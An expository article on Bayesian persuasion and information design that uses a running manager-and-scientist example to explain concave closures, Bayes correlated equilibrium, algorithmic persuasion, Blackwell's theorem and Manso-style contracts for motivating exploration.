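# Bayesian persuasion and information design: how a principal's prior over outcome models steers an agent's learning and investment

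## The principal, the agent and the outcome models

Information design is the study, within economic theory, of how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what the other will learn. In its best-known branch, Bayesian persuasion, a sender chooses an experiment, and a receiver sees the result, updates his beliefs using Bayes' rule and acts. The field borders on contract theory, in which one party influences the other through pay, and on a newer literature in which one party supplies the models that the other uses to interpret results. In all of this work, a principal wants something done, and an agent whose interests differ from hers decides whether to do it.

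For example, a research manager (the principal) may want a scientist on her staff (the agent) to try a new project. Both know that his routine project succeeds with probability 0.5. The new project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the idea behind it is sound and 0.1 if it is unsound. Nothing in the laboratory's records favours either possibility, so they give each a weight of 0.5.

The numbers are invented, but the structure is standard. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) analysed how to pay an agent who can use either a known work method or an untested one. In *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts*, Mudekereza (2026) kept that choice and gave the untested method two possible success rates, one higher than the known method's and one lower.

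### Models, weights and the mean

An outcome is what the manager and the scientist eventually observe, here a success or a failure. An outcome model is a probability distribution over the outcomes of an action. In the high model, the new project succeeds 80% of the time, and in the low model, it succeeds 10% of the time. The state is a fact about the world that affects the outcome and that nobody can observe yet. In this example, the state is which of the two models is true.

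The prior over models is the weight that the two parties place on each model before any result comes in. Mudekereza calls the set of models together with this prior a roadmap, which the principal communicates to the agent. In his example, the chief scientific officer of a materials laboratory hires a senior scientist to find a new compound. The laboratory's historical data, protocols and simulation tools yield a few scenarios for how the experiments might turn out, and the scientist can judge from its accumulated evidence how seriously to take each one.

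Averaging the models by their weights gives the mean model. For the new project, the mean probability of success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the high model has weight m, the mean is 0.1 + 0.7m. A scientist who trusts the models and cares only about succeeding on the next try needs only the mean to choose between the projects. Because 0.45 is below the routine project's 0.5, he stays with the routine project. He would switch once 0.1 + 0.7m reached 0.5, at m = 4/7, or about 0.57.

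If the manager communicates only the mean, the scientist can't learn from his results. A roadmap that gives 80% and 10% equal weight has a mean of 45%, and each success or failure shifts weight from one model to the other. If the roadmap contains only the model "45%", the scientist has nothing to reweigh, so he still puts the chance of success on the next try at 0.45 after any result.

### Learning from one result

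Bayes' rule determines the size of that shift. The scientist multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to the result he saw, then rescales the products to add up to one. The new weights are his posterior.

Suppose the agent tries the new project and it succeeds. The prior weight times the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the high model and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the low model, so the weight on the high model rises to 0.40 / 0.45, or 0.89. If the project fails, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the weight on the high model falls to 0.10 / 0.55, or 0.18. The mean model changes with the weights.

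| | Before any result | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the high model | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Weight on the low model | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Mean probability that the next try succeeds | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.23 |

The routine project's success rate of 0.5 lies between the new project's expected rate at the start, 0.45, and its expected rate after one success, 0.72. Manso uses this ordering to define an exploratory method, which initially looks worse than the conventional method but looks better after one success. If the new project had started at 0.6, the manager would not have needed to persuade the scientist that it was more likely to succeed. If a success had raised its rate only to 0.48, a single trial could not have changed what the scientist did next.

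### What the manager cannot see

The manager sees the results but not which project the scientist worked on, or how hard. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. In Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the agent chooses an effort level, and the principal sees only the payoff, which depends on both effort and luck. Holmström credits James Mirrlees with a more convenient formulation, in which the agent chooses a probability distribution over outcomes and the principal sees one draw from it.

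In the running example, the scientist chooses between a routine project with a 0.5 chance of success and a new project with a 0.45 chance. The manager wants him to choose the new project, but a success is weak evidence that he chose the routine one. In Holmström's analysis, the best pay scheme pays more for an outcome the more strongly that outcome indicates the action the principal wanted. A bonus for succeeding on the first try would therefore push the scientist towards the routine project, and Manso reaches the same conclusion in his own model. A bonus for failure would favour the new project, which fails 55% of the time, but the scientist can also fail by doing nothing, and Manso has to guard against that too.

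Beliefs enter here. Let a bonus for success be worth B to the scientist, in units of his own utility, and let the new project cost him k more in effort than the routine one. That extra effort is his investment. If he trusts the models, the bonus gives the new project an advantage of (mean probability − 0.5) × B, and he makes the investment when this advantage is at least k. At the prior weights the bracket is −0.05, so no bonus for success is large enough. After one success it is 0.22 and a bonus worth 4.5k will do. If he were certain of the high model, 3.3k would be enough. The project, its cost and the bonus rule are identical in all three cases, and only the weights in the scientist's head differ. (An agent who doubts the models themselves puts a lower value on risky pay, which makes matters harder for the manager.)

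The manager can make these calculations, and so predict what the scientist will do, only because the two share the same beliefs. Holmström and Mudekereza both assume this. Mudekereza argues that an employee will accept the weights of an organisation with a good record of classifying new scenarios, which seems reasonable for a large laboratory with decades of data but less so for a start-up. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption. In its model, the principal knows how the environment behaves, but the agent may have a wrong picture of it that leads him to make systematically poor decisions. The principal designs his pay around the picture he has.

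### Three instruments and their limits

The manager can change the evidence the scientist will see, the pay he will receive, or the roadmap he uses to interpret both, and each of these tools is limited in a different way.

To alter the evidence, she chooses a signal, a rule that produces observable results with probabilities that depend on the true state. She might commission a pilot study and decide how strict its test should be. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this instrument alone. The sender cannot pay the receiver or otherwise change his payoffs, both start from the same prior, and the sender cannot distort or hide results. Bayes' rule still constrains her, because the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to the prior. In one trial of the new project, for example, results with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55 lead to posteriors of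 0.89 and 0.18, which average to the prior of 0.5 after rounding. So the manager cannot design a study that makes the scientist more optimistic whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, since for any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it. She can still influence the scientist's choice, which changes at a weight of 0.57, by designing a study with a result that moves the weight to that point.

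When the principal uses pay to motivate the agent, she works with a given set of beliefs and is limited by the wage bill. In Holmström's formulation, she looks for the most profitable scheme under which the agent does at least as well by accepting the job as he could elsewhere, and at least as well by taking the action she wants as by taking any other. If he dislikes risk, he values pay that varies with results at less than its average, and the principal has to make up the difference. Mudekereza's principal solves a similar problem, minimising the wages she expects to pay under the mean model. She must also attach the bonus to the right outcome because, as the negative bracket above shows, a bonus attached to the wrong one fails however large it is.

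The manager can also use the roadmap to change the scientist's prior. Suppose she tells him that the high model deserves a weight of 0.7, and he believes her. The mean rises to 0.59, and a success bonus worth about 11k is now enough to get the new project started, although nobody has run an experiment. If she removed the low model from the list altogether, the mean would be 0.8. Bayes' rule allows both changes, because it determines how a prior is updated but not how it is chosen. What limits her is credibility, which Mudekereza models by giving the organisation a baseline prior that it can defend, for example because that prior has outperformed others in the past or because scientific evidence supports it, and by imposing a cost on the principal that grows as she moves away from it.

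The credibility cost is the least certain of the three limits. Bayes' rule is arithmetic if the agent is rational, and the manager can look up the wage bill. But the credibility cost is an assumption about how people react to an announcement they have reason to suspect, and a free parameter in the model sets how steep it is. When this cost is low, the manager has a great deal of power over her scientist. If she says 0.7 when the laboratory's evidence supports only 0.5, she is using that power to put him on a project that is more likely to fail than he thinks.

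### Where the ideas come from

The study of strategic information goes back to the 1960s, when Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote reports for the US disarmament agency analysing repeated games in which one player knows something the other does not (Forges, *56 years of cheap talk*). The informed player's early moves do not affect his long-run payoff, but they reveal some of what he knows and so act as a signal. *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) traces two later literatures to this work, which differ in whether the informed party can lie.

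*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the best-known paper on the first kind. Its sender already knows the facts and may report them as vaguely as she likes to a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium she reports only the range in which the truth lies. Economists call such costless messages cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper belongs to the second kind, and they acknowledge that Aumann and Maschler had solved a mathematically analogous problem. A research manager who already knows whether the idea is sound has a reason to slant what she says, so the scientist will discount it. But if she chooses a study before either of them knows, and cannot suppress its result, he can take the result at face value.

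In the separate literature on hidden action, Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) showed when information beyond the payoff lets the principal write a better contract. Manso's model added learning to this literature.

The roadmap has a different origin. Mudekereza takes the word from *Managing the Unknown* (2006), a manual by Christoph Loch, Arnoud De Meyer and Michael Pich for running projects in unfamiliar territory. In a passage he quotes, they hold that even a bad map is useful, because it gets a team moving and leads it to better sources of information. *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006), a working paper from the same year, compares an expedition up a mapped mountain with one up an unmapped mountain. The first team executes a plan, while the second has to revise its plan as it climbs, and a sponsor who punishes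 every departure from the original target will get people hurt.

Their main case is Circored, a plant that the American company Cleveland Cliffs and the German company Lurgi began building in 1997 to turn iron ore into briquettes by a new process. The team had listed the risks in detail, along with each one's estimated impact and a planned response. After the start-up began in 1999, the listed problems hardly occurred. Most of the trouble came from problems nobody had listed, and each round of repairs meant days of cooling and reheating the plant. The board lost confidence and replaced the project's leaders in the spring of 2000. The plant reached its technical goals a year later.

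Circored is a difficult case for representing a roadmap as a set of weighted models. A list of scenarios with probabilities closely resembles the risk lists that failed there, and De Meyer and colleagues warn that such lists make a team believe it has already thought of everything. Economists call a set of models misspecified when it does not contain the true model, and reweighting the set cannot add the missing model. Mudekereza responds by leaving the list incomplete and changing the agent. His scientist accepts the weights as the best summary of what the laboratory knows, but fears that every model on the list is wrong.

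## Choosing what the agent will observe

Kamenica and Gentzkow set out the persuasion game in this order:

1. The sender and the receiver share a prior over the possible states.
2. The sender chooses a signal.
3. The receiver sees which signal she chose and which result it produced.
4. He updates the prior with Bayes' rule.
5. He takes the action with the highest expected payoff at his posterior. If two actions tie, he takes the one she prefers.

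The sender can work out in advance what the agent will do after each result, so she picks the signal with the highest expected payoff for herself. She doesn't have to know the state, even afterwards. Bergemann and Morris (2019) note in *Information Design* that a prosecutor can set up an investigation whose evidence depends on whether the defendant is guilty, even if she never finds out.

### The prosecutor and the judge

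In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so he convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires her to report everything she finds.

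If she presents no evidence, the judge always acquits. If her investigation settles the question, he convicts the guilty and nobody else, which is 30% of defendants. Her best investigation has two possible results, g and i. A guilty defendant always produces g. An innocent one produces g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. For every 100 defendants, the numbers come out like this:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Posterior probability of guilt | Verdict |
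|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict |
| i | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants although he knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She can't get a higher conviction rate, because he convicts on an investigation result only if at least half of the defendants with that result are guilty. With 30 guilty defendants in 100, he can therefore convict at most 60. He reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if he had acquitted everyone.

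### What Bayes' rule permits

The prosecutor could run any number of investigations, so Kamenica and Gentzkow simplify her problem by searching over the judge's possible posteriors instead. This works because the posteriors must average to the prior and are otherwise unconstrained. Both parts of this claim have short proofs.

Write p(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, π(s | ω) for the probability that the signal produces result s in that state, τ(s) for the overall probability of s, and μ(ω | s) for the posterior. Bayes' rule is

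μ(ω | s) = p(ω) × π(s | ω) / τ(s).

Multiplying both sides by τ(s) and summing over all results turns the left side into the average posterior, weighted by the probability of each result. The right side becomes p(ω), because the probabilities of the results in any state add up to one. So the average posterior equals the prior, whatever the signal.

For the other half, start from any list of posteriors and probabilities that averages to the prior, and define a signal by

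π(s | ω) = μ(ω | s) × τ(s) / p(ω).

These numbers are never negative, and in each state they add up to p(ω) / p(ω) = 1 because the posteriors average to the prior, so they form a valid signal. Result s then occurs with overall probability τ(s), and a receiver who sees it and applies Bayes' rule arrives at μ(ω | s). Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors Bayes plausible if the posteriors average to the prior.

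The prosecutor wants a posterior of 0.5 as often as possible. She can get it 60% of the time if the posterior is 0 in the other 40%, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The formula gives the investigation that produces these posteriors. The probability of g is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for a guilty defendant and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for an innocent one.

She also never needs more results than the judge has actions. Suppose two results would each lead him to convict. If she merges them, he knows only that one of the two occurred, and convicting is still best because it was best in either case. She can therefore make each result a recommendation of one action.

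### Reading the optimum off a graph

With two states, a belief is a single number, so the sender's problem fits on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the receiver's belief, and the vertical axis shows the sender's payoff from the action the receiver takes at that belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is flat at 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1 and stays there.

A signal with two results splits the prior into two posteriors. Its value is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. The best signal uses the line that is highest there. The greatest heights for all possible priors form the concave closure, which is the smallest concave function that never falls below the graph. The prosecutor's closure is twice the belief up to 0.5 and stays at 1 after that, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. The sloped part of the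 closure ends at 0 and 0.5, which are the posteriors that the best investigation produces. The technique comes from Aumann and Maschler, according to the review *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026).

Persuasion helps the sender when the concave closure of her payoff lies above the payoff's graph at the prior. If her payoff is concave in the belief, no line between two points on the graph rises above it, so she does best to reveal nothing. If it is convex, she does best to reveal everything.

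Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. The politician sets a policy equal to his expectation of the socially best one, ω. The lobbyist's ideal policy puts weight α on ω and the rest on a fixed extreme position, and her payoff falls with the square of the distance from that ideal. Apart from terms that no study can change, her expected payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's expectation. This is convex when α is above one half, so she funds a study that reveals everything, and concave when α is below one half, so she funds none. Her choice doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed position is, because that position affects only the terms that no study can change.

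Industry-funded studies, however, often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs differ from those in the example. The last explanation deserves the most attention, because the prosecutor's investigation also errs only in her favour even though the judge is perfectly rational. Unlike the politician, who can adjust his policy by any amount, the judge chooses between two verdicts.

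With a finite number of actions, persuasion nearly always helps the sender if there is some finding she would want to share. At the prior, the receiver usually strictly prefers one action, so slightly bad news doesn't change what he does and leaves the sender no worse off. Because his posteriors must average to the prior, sending that bad news lets her send good news at other times, and if the good news is strong enough, it changes his action.

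### What the best signals have in common

When the judge acquits, which is the outcome the prosecutor likes least, he is certain that the defendant is innocent. If the investigation returned i for some guilty defendants, the prosecutor could redesign it to return g for them instead. Result g would then be more frequent and stronger evidence of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when an optimal signal leads the receiver to take the sender's worst action, he puts no weight on any state in which another action would be as good for him.

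When the judge convicts, he is indifferent between the two verdicts. If he strictly preferred to convict after g, the prosecutor could let a few more innocent defendants produce g and the judge would still convict. This property is also general, apart from some knife-edge cases in which the sender's payoff depends on the state as well as the action. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply both properties to a car salesman, who should tell some customers that the car is wrong for them. The remaining customers are then barely willing to buy.

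The best signal is fragile because it leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting after g. Suppose his prior is actually 0.29 and the prosecutor still designs for 0.3. After g, his posterior is 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.71 × 3/7), or 0.488, so he acquits everyone and her conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. Li and Lin (2026) point out in *Learning to Design Information* that a signal that is optimal for one prior can perform arbitrarily badly under another very close to it. Here the prosecutor can protect herself with only a small loss in convictions. If innocent defendants produce g 40% of the time instead of 43%, the judge convicts after g even with a prior of 0.29, and if the probability of guilt is 0.3, her conviction rate is still 58%.

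If the receiver may pick any action that is nearly best for him, the argument for merging results no longer works, because he may respond differently to the merged result. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) gives examples with only two actions and three states in which simple recommendations earn the sender at most half of what a richer signal would.

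### A test for the new project

The research manager can use this to design a pilot study. Suppose for now that the scientist gets no bonus, the new project takes no extra effort, and he wants only to succeed on the next try. The manager wants him to try the new project whichever model is true.

The agent tries the option only if he puts a weight of at least 4/7 on the high model, so at the prior of 0.5 he never does. A study that settled which model is true would get him to try it half the time. The graph of the manager's payoff against the weight he gives the high model jumps from 0 to 1 at 4/7, so its concave closure up to that point is a line with height 7/4 times the weight. At 0.5 the height is 0.875, so the best study gets him to try the option seven times in eight. It leaves him with a weight of 4/7 on the high model those seven times, and zero otherwise.

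According to the formula, the study returns "go" with probability (4/7 × 7/8) / (1/2) = 1 under the high model and (3/7 × 7/8) / (1/2) = 0.75 under the low model. On average, seven out of eight such studies would return "go", and the idea would be unsound in three of those seven. After a "go", the new project looks exactly as good to him as the routine one, so he agrees to try it.

Bergemann and Morris reach the same answer without a graph. In their example, a government recommends investment to a firm that gains x in a good state and loses 1 in a bad one, with both states equally likely. The firm follows the recommendation if its expected gain is at least as large as its expected loss, a condition they call obedience. The government does best by always recommending investment in the good state and recommending it with probability x in the bad one. The scientist gains 0.3 in success probability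 by switching under the high model and loses 0.4 under the low one, so scaling the loss to 1 gives x = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The manager persuades him so often because the prior is already close to the threshold. With a prior weight of 0.2 on the high model, the same kind of study would work only 35% of the time. If the routine project's success rate fell to 0.45, he would try the new one without persuasion, and she would have no reason to run a study. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that as the two parties' interests become more aligned, the sender's payoff never falls, but the receiver may learn less.

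A laboratory may not be able to build a test with exactly these error rates. Kamenica and Gentzkow deal with this by redefining the state as the result of the most informative test available. The sender then chooses how much to blur that result. Suppose the laboratory's best test identifies the true model 80% of the time. The scientist's weight on the high model can then range only from 0.2 to 0.8. The best line on the graph runs from 0.2 to 4/7, and the manager gets him to try the project 81% of the time instead of 87.5%. The drop is small because she would not have used most of a perfect test's precision.

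Information the scientist already has can hurt her more. Suppose he has run a check that is right 80% of the time under either model, and she can see the result. If it was favourable, his weight on the high model is 0.8 and he is willing to go ahead, so she needs no study. If it was unfavourable, the weight is 0.2 and her best study persuades him 35% of the time. The two results are equally likely, so he tries the project 67.5% of the time. A check that was right only 55% of the time would make no difference, because neither result would change his action by itself. Bergemann and Morris find both effects in their investment example, where the government has no influence once the firm knows the state for certain.

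### Several agents

Suppose the manager has two scientists who could each try the new project. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works if both must see the same result, or if each scientist cares only about his own project and the manager's payoff is the sum of what she gets from each. It fails if the scientists' payoffs depend on each other's choices and she can write to them privately. Each scientist then has to guess what the other has been told, so his own belief about the project no longer determines what he does.

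Information design in the wider sense covers this case. In Bergemann and Morris's framework, the designer chooses a decision rule, which gives the probability of each combination of recommendations in each state. The rule is obedient if no agent, knowing the rule but seeing only his own recommendation, can do better by departing from that recommendation. They call an obedient rule a Bayes correlated equilibrium. They showed earlier, in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (2016), that these rules describe exactly the outcomes that can arise when players may observe signals beyond those they already have. The obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities, so the designer can find her best rule by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints.

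Whether the manager should send the same message to both scientists depends on how their projects interact. The numbers below come from applying Bergemann and Morris's analysis to the running example. In every case she recommends the new project to both scientists whenever the high model is true.

| If both try the new project, each one's chance of success | Best messages under the low model | How often each gets a "go" under the low model |
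|---|---|---|
| does not change | The same or separate | 75% |
| rises by 4 percentage points | The same to both | 94% |
| falls by 4 percentage points | Separate, and different as often as possible | 62.5% |

In the middle row, the scientists might share equipment. If both go ahead, each gains 0.34 under the high model and loses 0.36 under the low one, so they will follow a common "go" message sent up to 34/36 of the time (94.4%) under the low model. With separate, independent messages the figure would be 93.8%, so nearly all of the improvement over 75% comes from the shared equipment rather than the shared message. In the last row, the figure for a common message would be only 59%, perhaps because the scientists compete for the same equipment.

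These figures also assume that each scientist expects the other to follow the recommendation. With the shared equipment, a scientist who expects his colleague to stay on the routine project compares a gain of 0.3 under the high model with a loss of 0.4 under the low one, weighted by 0.94. The loss is larger, so he stays too. There is therefore also an equilibrium in which both ignore the message, a problem that doesn't arise with a single agent. Bergemann and Morris assume for most of their analysis that the designer can choose which equilibrium the agents play. They acknowledge that recommendations alone may not be enough if she has to plan for the worst one.

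Private messages have their greatest effect when the manager needs only one of the two scientists to try the project. Assuming no interaction between the scientists, she tells both to go under the high model, and under the low model she picks one at random and tells only him. A scientist who gets a "go" then puts a weight of 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 on the high model, which is above the 4/7 he needs to try the project, so at least one of them always tries it. With a common message, the probability that at least one tries it is at most 87.5%.

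The scientists must not see each other's messages, since two conflicting messages would reveal that the low model is true. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) studies organisations in which some people see what others have been told. In one example, a supplier needs at least two of three managers to buy a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. One manager buys if the probability that it is good is at least 1/2, and the others require 2/3. If each manager sees only their own report, the supplier always succeeds. If the manager with the 1/2 threshold also sees the other two managers' reports, but those two see only their own, the probability of success falls to 5/6. If the three form a chain in which each also sees every report sent to those below, it falls to 3/4.

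Bayes correlated equilibrium is useful even when nobody is designing the signals. It covers every signal the agents might receive, so an outside observer can use it to work out which behavior is possible without knowing what they have learned. For a single scientist, obedience requires 0.3 times his probability of trying the project under the high model to be at least 0.4 times his probability under the low one. So whatever he hears from colleagues or reads in journals, he is at most 75% as likely to try an unsound idea as a sound one.

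### Beyond small cases

With more than three states, the sender's payoff no longer fits on a graph, and finding the concave closure directly can be very difficult. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) gives a way to check a proposed answer. The method assigns a number to each state so that the average number at every belief is at least the sender's payoff there. Because posteriors average to the prior, the average at the prior is an upper limit on the sender's expected payoff from any signal. In the running example, assigning 0 to the low model and 1.75 to the high model meets the condition at every belief. The average at the prior is 0.875, so no study can get the scientist to try the project more than 87.5% of the time. With many states, however, the sender still has to find the right numbers.

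Economists understand persuasion problems best when only the average state matters to both parties. *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2025) describes the general case as "far less well understood". The paper assumes that the receiver picks a point on a scale, such as how much to invest, and that his expected payoff has a single peak. An optimal signal then never needs to combine more than two states in one result, although which states to pair depends on both parties' preferences.

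Problem size is a separate obstacle. Dughmi and Xu (2015) observe in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a linear programme with one variable for each combination of state and action solves any finite problem with one receiver. But if the scientist could choose among 20 projects, each with its own high and low model, there would be 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Dughmi and Xu find a fast exact method for when the projects' payoffs are independent and follow the same distribution. If the payoffs are independent but follow different distributions, even computing the value of the best signal is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast method.

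The sender can get close to the best signal by drawing a random sample of states and solving the smaller problem. The resulting signal may recommend an action that is slightly worse for the receiver than another. Since the best signals leave him indifferent, even a small error could lead him to ignore the recommendation. Dughmi and Xu show that any fast method that learns about the states only by sampling faces this trade-off between getting close to the best signal and making recommendations the receiver is sure to follow.

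With several receivers, public messages are harder to design than private ones. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, consider receivers who each choose between two actions and don't affect one another. They prove that even approximating the best public signal to within a constant factor is NP-hard, which means computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do it. The difficulty comes from the number of states, since according to *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a fast algorithm exists when that number is fixed, under a mild technical condition. Zabarnyi finds that hierarchies also make some private messages hard to design. If the sender's gains grow with each additional person who agrees, the problem is NP-hard even when the organisation consists of chains of three people.

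All of these results assume that one study can cover the whole state. In a real organisation, an engineering team might assess the cost of a project and a marketing team the demand for it. Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, work out what the sender loses when each source sees only its own part. In their simplest example, two independent components are each worth 1 or −2 with equal probability, and the receiver acts if he expects the total to be at least zero. A study of both components can group together every case except the one in which both are bad. The average total in that group is zero, so the receiver acts 3/4 of the time. With separate reports, the sender can achieve at most 3/5, which she does by having one source report nothing. The loss can be much larger. If a joint study would persuade the receiver to act with probability q, two separate ones may do so with a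 probability close to q², so a 10% chance could become 1%. If the components are independent and the receiver cares about their sum, adding more sources lowers this worst case by at most a constant factor.

Finally, the sender may not know the receiver's prior. Li and Lin let her learn it by dealing with the same receiver many times. His action after each signal reveals whether his prior is above or below some cutoff, so she can narrow the range step by step. He might act against his immediate interest to mislead her, so she waits a number of rounds before using what she has learned. If he cares less about later rounds than about the current one, this delay leaves him little to gain from deceiving her. The sender's average loss then shrinks quickly towards zero as the rounds go on. A manager commissioning a single study has no earlier rounds to learn from, and would do better to set the rate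 of false "go" results a little below 75%.

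## What a trial is worth, and how pay or disclosure gets it made

A manager who designs a pilot study cares about what the scientist does afterwards, while the scientist cares about whether the study helps him choose well. Economists measure that help by the value of information, which is the expected payoff from deciding after seeing the result minus the expected payoff from deciding on the prior alone. For a single decision-maker who uses Bayes' rule, it is never negative, because he can always ignore the result.

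A trial can be worth nothing to the person who learns from it, though. The investigation that is best for the prosecutor leaves the judge right 70% of the time, the same as with no investigation. An investigation that settled the question would be worth 0.3 to the judge. Similarly, the study that is best for the manager doesn't help the scientist, whose chance of success is 0.5 whatever the result. If a study told him which model is true, he would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, a gain of 0.15.

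### Comparing experiments

In 1951 David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is worth at least as much as another to every decision-maker, whatever the decision. Experiment B is a garbling of experiment A if someone who sees only A's result can reproduce B by adding random noise. According to Blackwell's theorem, three conditions are equivalent:

- Everyone who maximises expected utility does at least as well with A as with B, in every decision problem.
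- B is a garbling of A.
- Whatever probabilities of each action in each state a person can achieve with B, he can also achieve with A.

If B is A with noise added, someone with A's result can add the noise himself and do whatever he would have done with B, so he can't do worse. Conversely, suppose B lets the scientist try the new project 90% of the time under the high model and 20% of the time under the low one, and A does not. The patterns that A allows form a convex set, since he can randomise between any two of them. For any pattern outside a convex set, some payoffs make it better than every pattern inside. A scientist with those payoffs would prefer B.

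The manager's best study is a garbling of a perfect test, because she could produce it by running the perfect test and reporting three-quarters of the bad results as "go". So no scientist would prefer her study to the perfect test, whatever his routine project is. She prefers her own study because it gets him to try the new project more often.

Blackwell's theorem leaves most pairs of experiments unranked. Compare the manager's study with a check that is right 60% of the time under either model. A favourable check raises the scientist's weight on the high model to 0.6, just past his threshold of 4/7. The check is therefore worth 0.01 to him, while her study is worth nothing. But if his routine project succeeded only 24% of the time, he would start out willing to try the new one, and only bad news could change his mind. Her study would prove the idea unsound one time in eight, which would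 make it worth 0.0175. The check would be worth nothing, because even an unfavourable result would leave the new project with a 38% chance of success.

### Two attempts instead of one

The scientist can also learn about the new project by trying it, but his first attempt is then less likely to succeed. Suppose he works for two periods and each success is worth 1 to him. For now, there is no bonus and both projects take the same effort.

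If the agent does routine work in both periods, he expects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 successes. If he tries the new project first, a success raises the project's chance of success to 0.722, so he should stay with it. A failure lowers that chance to 0.23, so he should go back to routine work. This plan gives him 0.45 expected successes in the first period. The second period adds 0.45 × 0.722 = 0.325 from the case where the first try succeeds and 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 from the case where it fails, for a total of 1.05.

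He gives up 0.05 in the first period and gains 0.10 in the second. This gain is the value of the information in one trial, or two-thirds of what a perfect study would be worth. It comes entirely from successes, because after a failure he returns to the work he would have done anyway.

The same calculation shows how the prior steers his investment. If the high model has weight m, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.7m. The chance of two successes in a row is 0.64m + 0.01(1 − m), or 0.01 + 0.63m. The chance of a failure followed by a routine success is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7m), or 0.45 − 0.35m. These three probabilities sum to 0.56 + 0.98m, which reaches 1 when m is about 0.45.

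With one period to work, the scientist needs a weight of 0.57 to try the project. With two periods he needs 0.45, and with three he needs 0.38, because he can use what he learns for longer. If his weight is between 0.45 and 0.57, a scientist with two periods tries a project that he thinks is worse than his routine one.

Manso gives the condition for any pair of projects. Let p be the routine success rate and s the new project's rate after one success. The agent should try the new project if its initial rate is at least

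p − p(s − p) / (1 + s − p).

The subtracted term is the reduction in initial odds he would accept in exchange for information. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.722, it is 0.09, so he would accept odds as low as 0.41.

The mean model alone therefore no longer determines his choice. With a single 45% model he has nothing to learn, so trying the project would lower his expected payoff by 0.05. When the roadmap splits the same mean into 80% and 10% models, he tries the project. A manager could also change his choice by shifting the weights. If the laboratory's evidence supported a weight of 0.40 on the 80% model, exploring would yield 0.95 and he should stay with routine work. If she told him the weight was 0.50 and he believed her, he would explore, expecting 1.05.

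### What to pay for

In Manso's contract model, the agent cares only about his pay and effort, not about success itself. He can also idle. Suppose idling takes the scientist no effort and succeeds 25% of the time, which is Manso's illustrative figure. Routine work takes 1 unit of effort per period, and the new project takes 2. Both parties are risk-neutral, wages can't fall below zero, and the manager sees only the results.

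Before he starts, she commits to a wage for each first-period result and for each sequence of two results. He has three options at the start, three after a success and three after a failure, so he has 27 possible plans. She looks for the cheapest wages under which his best plan is to try the new project, continue after a success and return to routine work after a failure. In the table, "exploring" means following this plan.

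| Results | Probability if he explores | Probability if he does routine work twice | Ratio | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.325 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 18 |
| Success, failure | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 0.275 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Failure, failure | 0.275 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0 |

Two successes in a row are the best evidence that the agent explored, because a first success on the new project usually means that the high model is true and another success is likely. For the same reason, a success followed by a failure is the best evidence that he did not explore. If the manager paid for the first success as soon as it arrived, she would reward both sequences. By waiting for the second outcome, she can reward only two successes in a row.

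The wage of 4 keeps him from idling after a failure. Routine work raises his chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, so a wage of 4 just offsets the one unit of effort it takes. The wage of 18 for two successes compensates him for the extra effort of exploring. If he explores, he expects to spend 1.45 periods on the new project, at one extra unit of effort each. Exploring also raises his chance of two successes by 0.075 and his chance of recovering from a failure by 0.025. The wage w for two successes must therefore satisfy 0.075w + 0.025 × 4 ≥ 1.45, which requires w ≥ 18.

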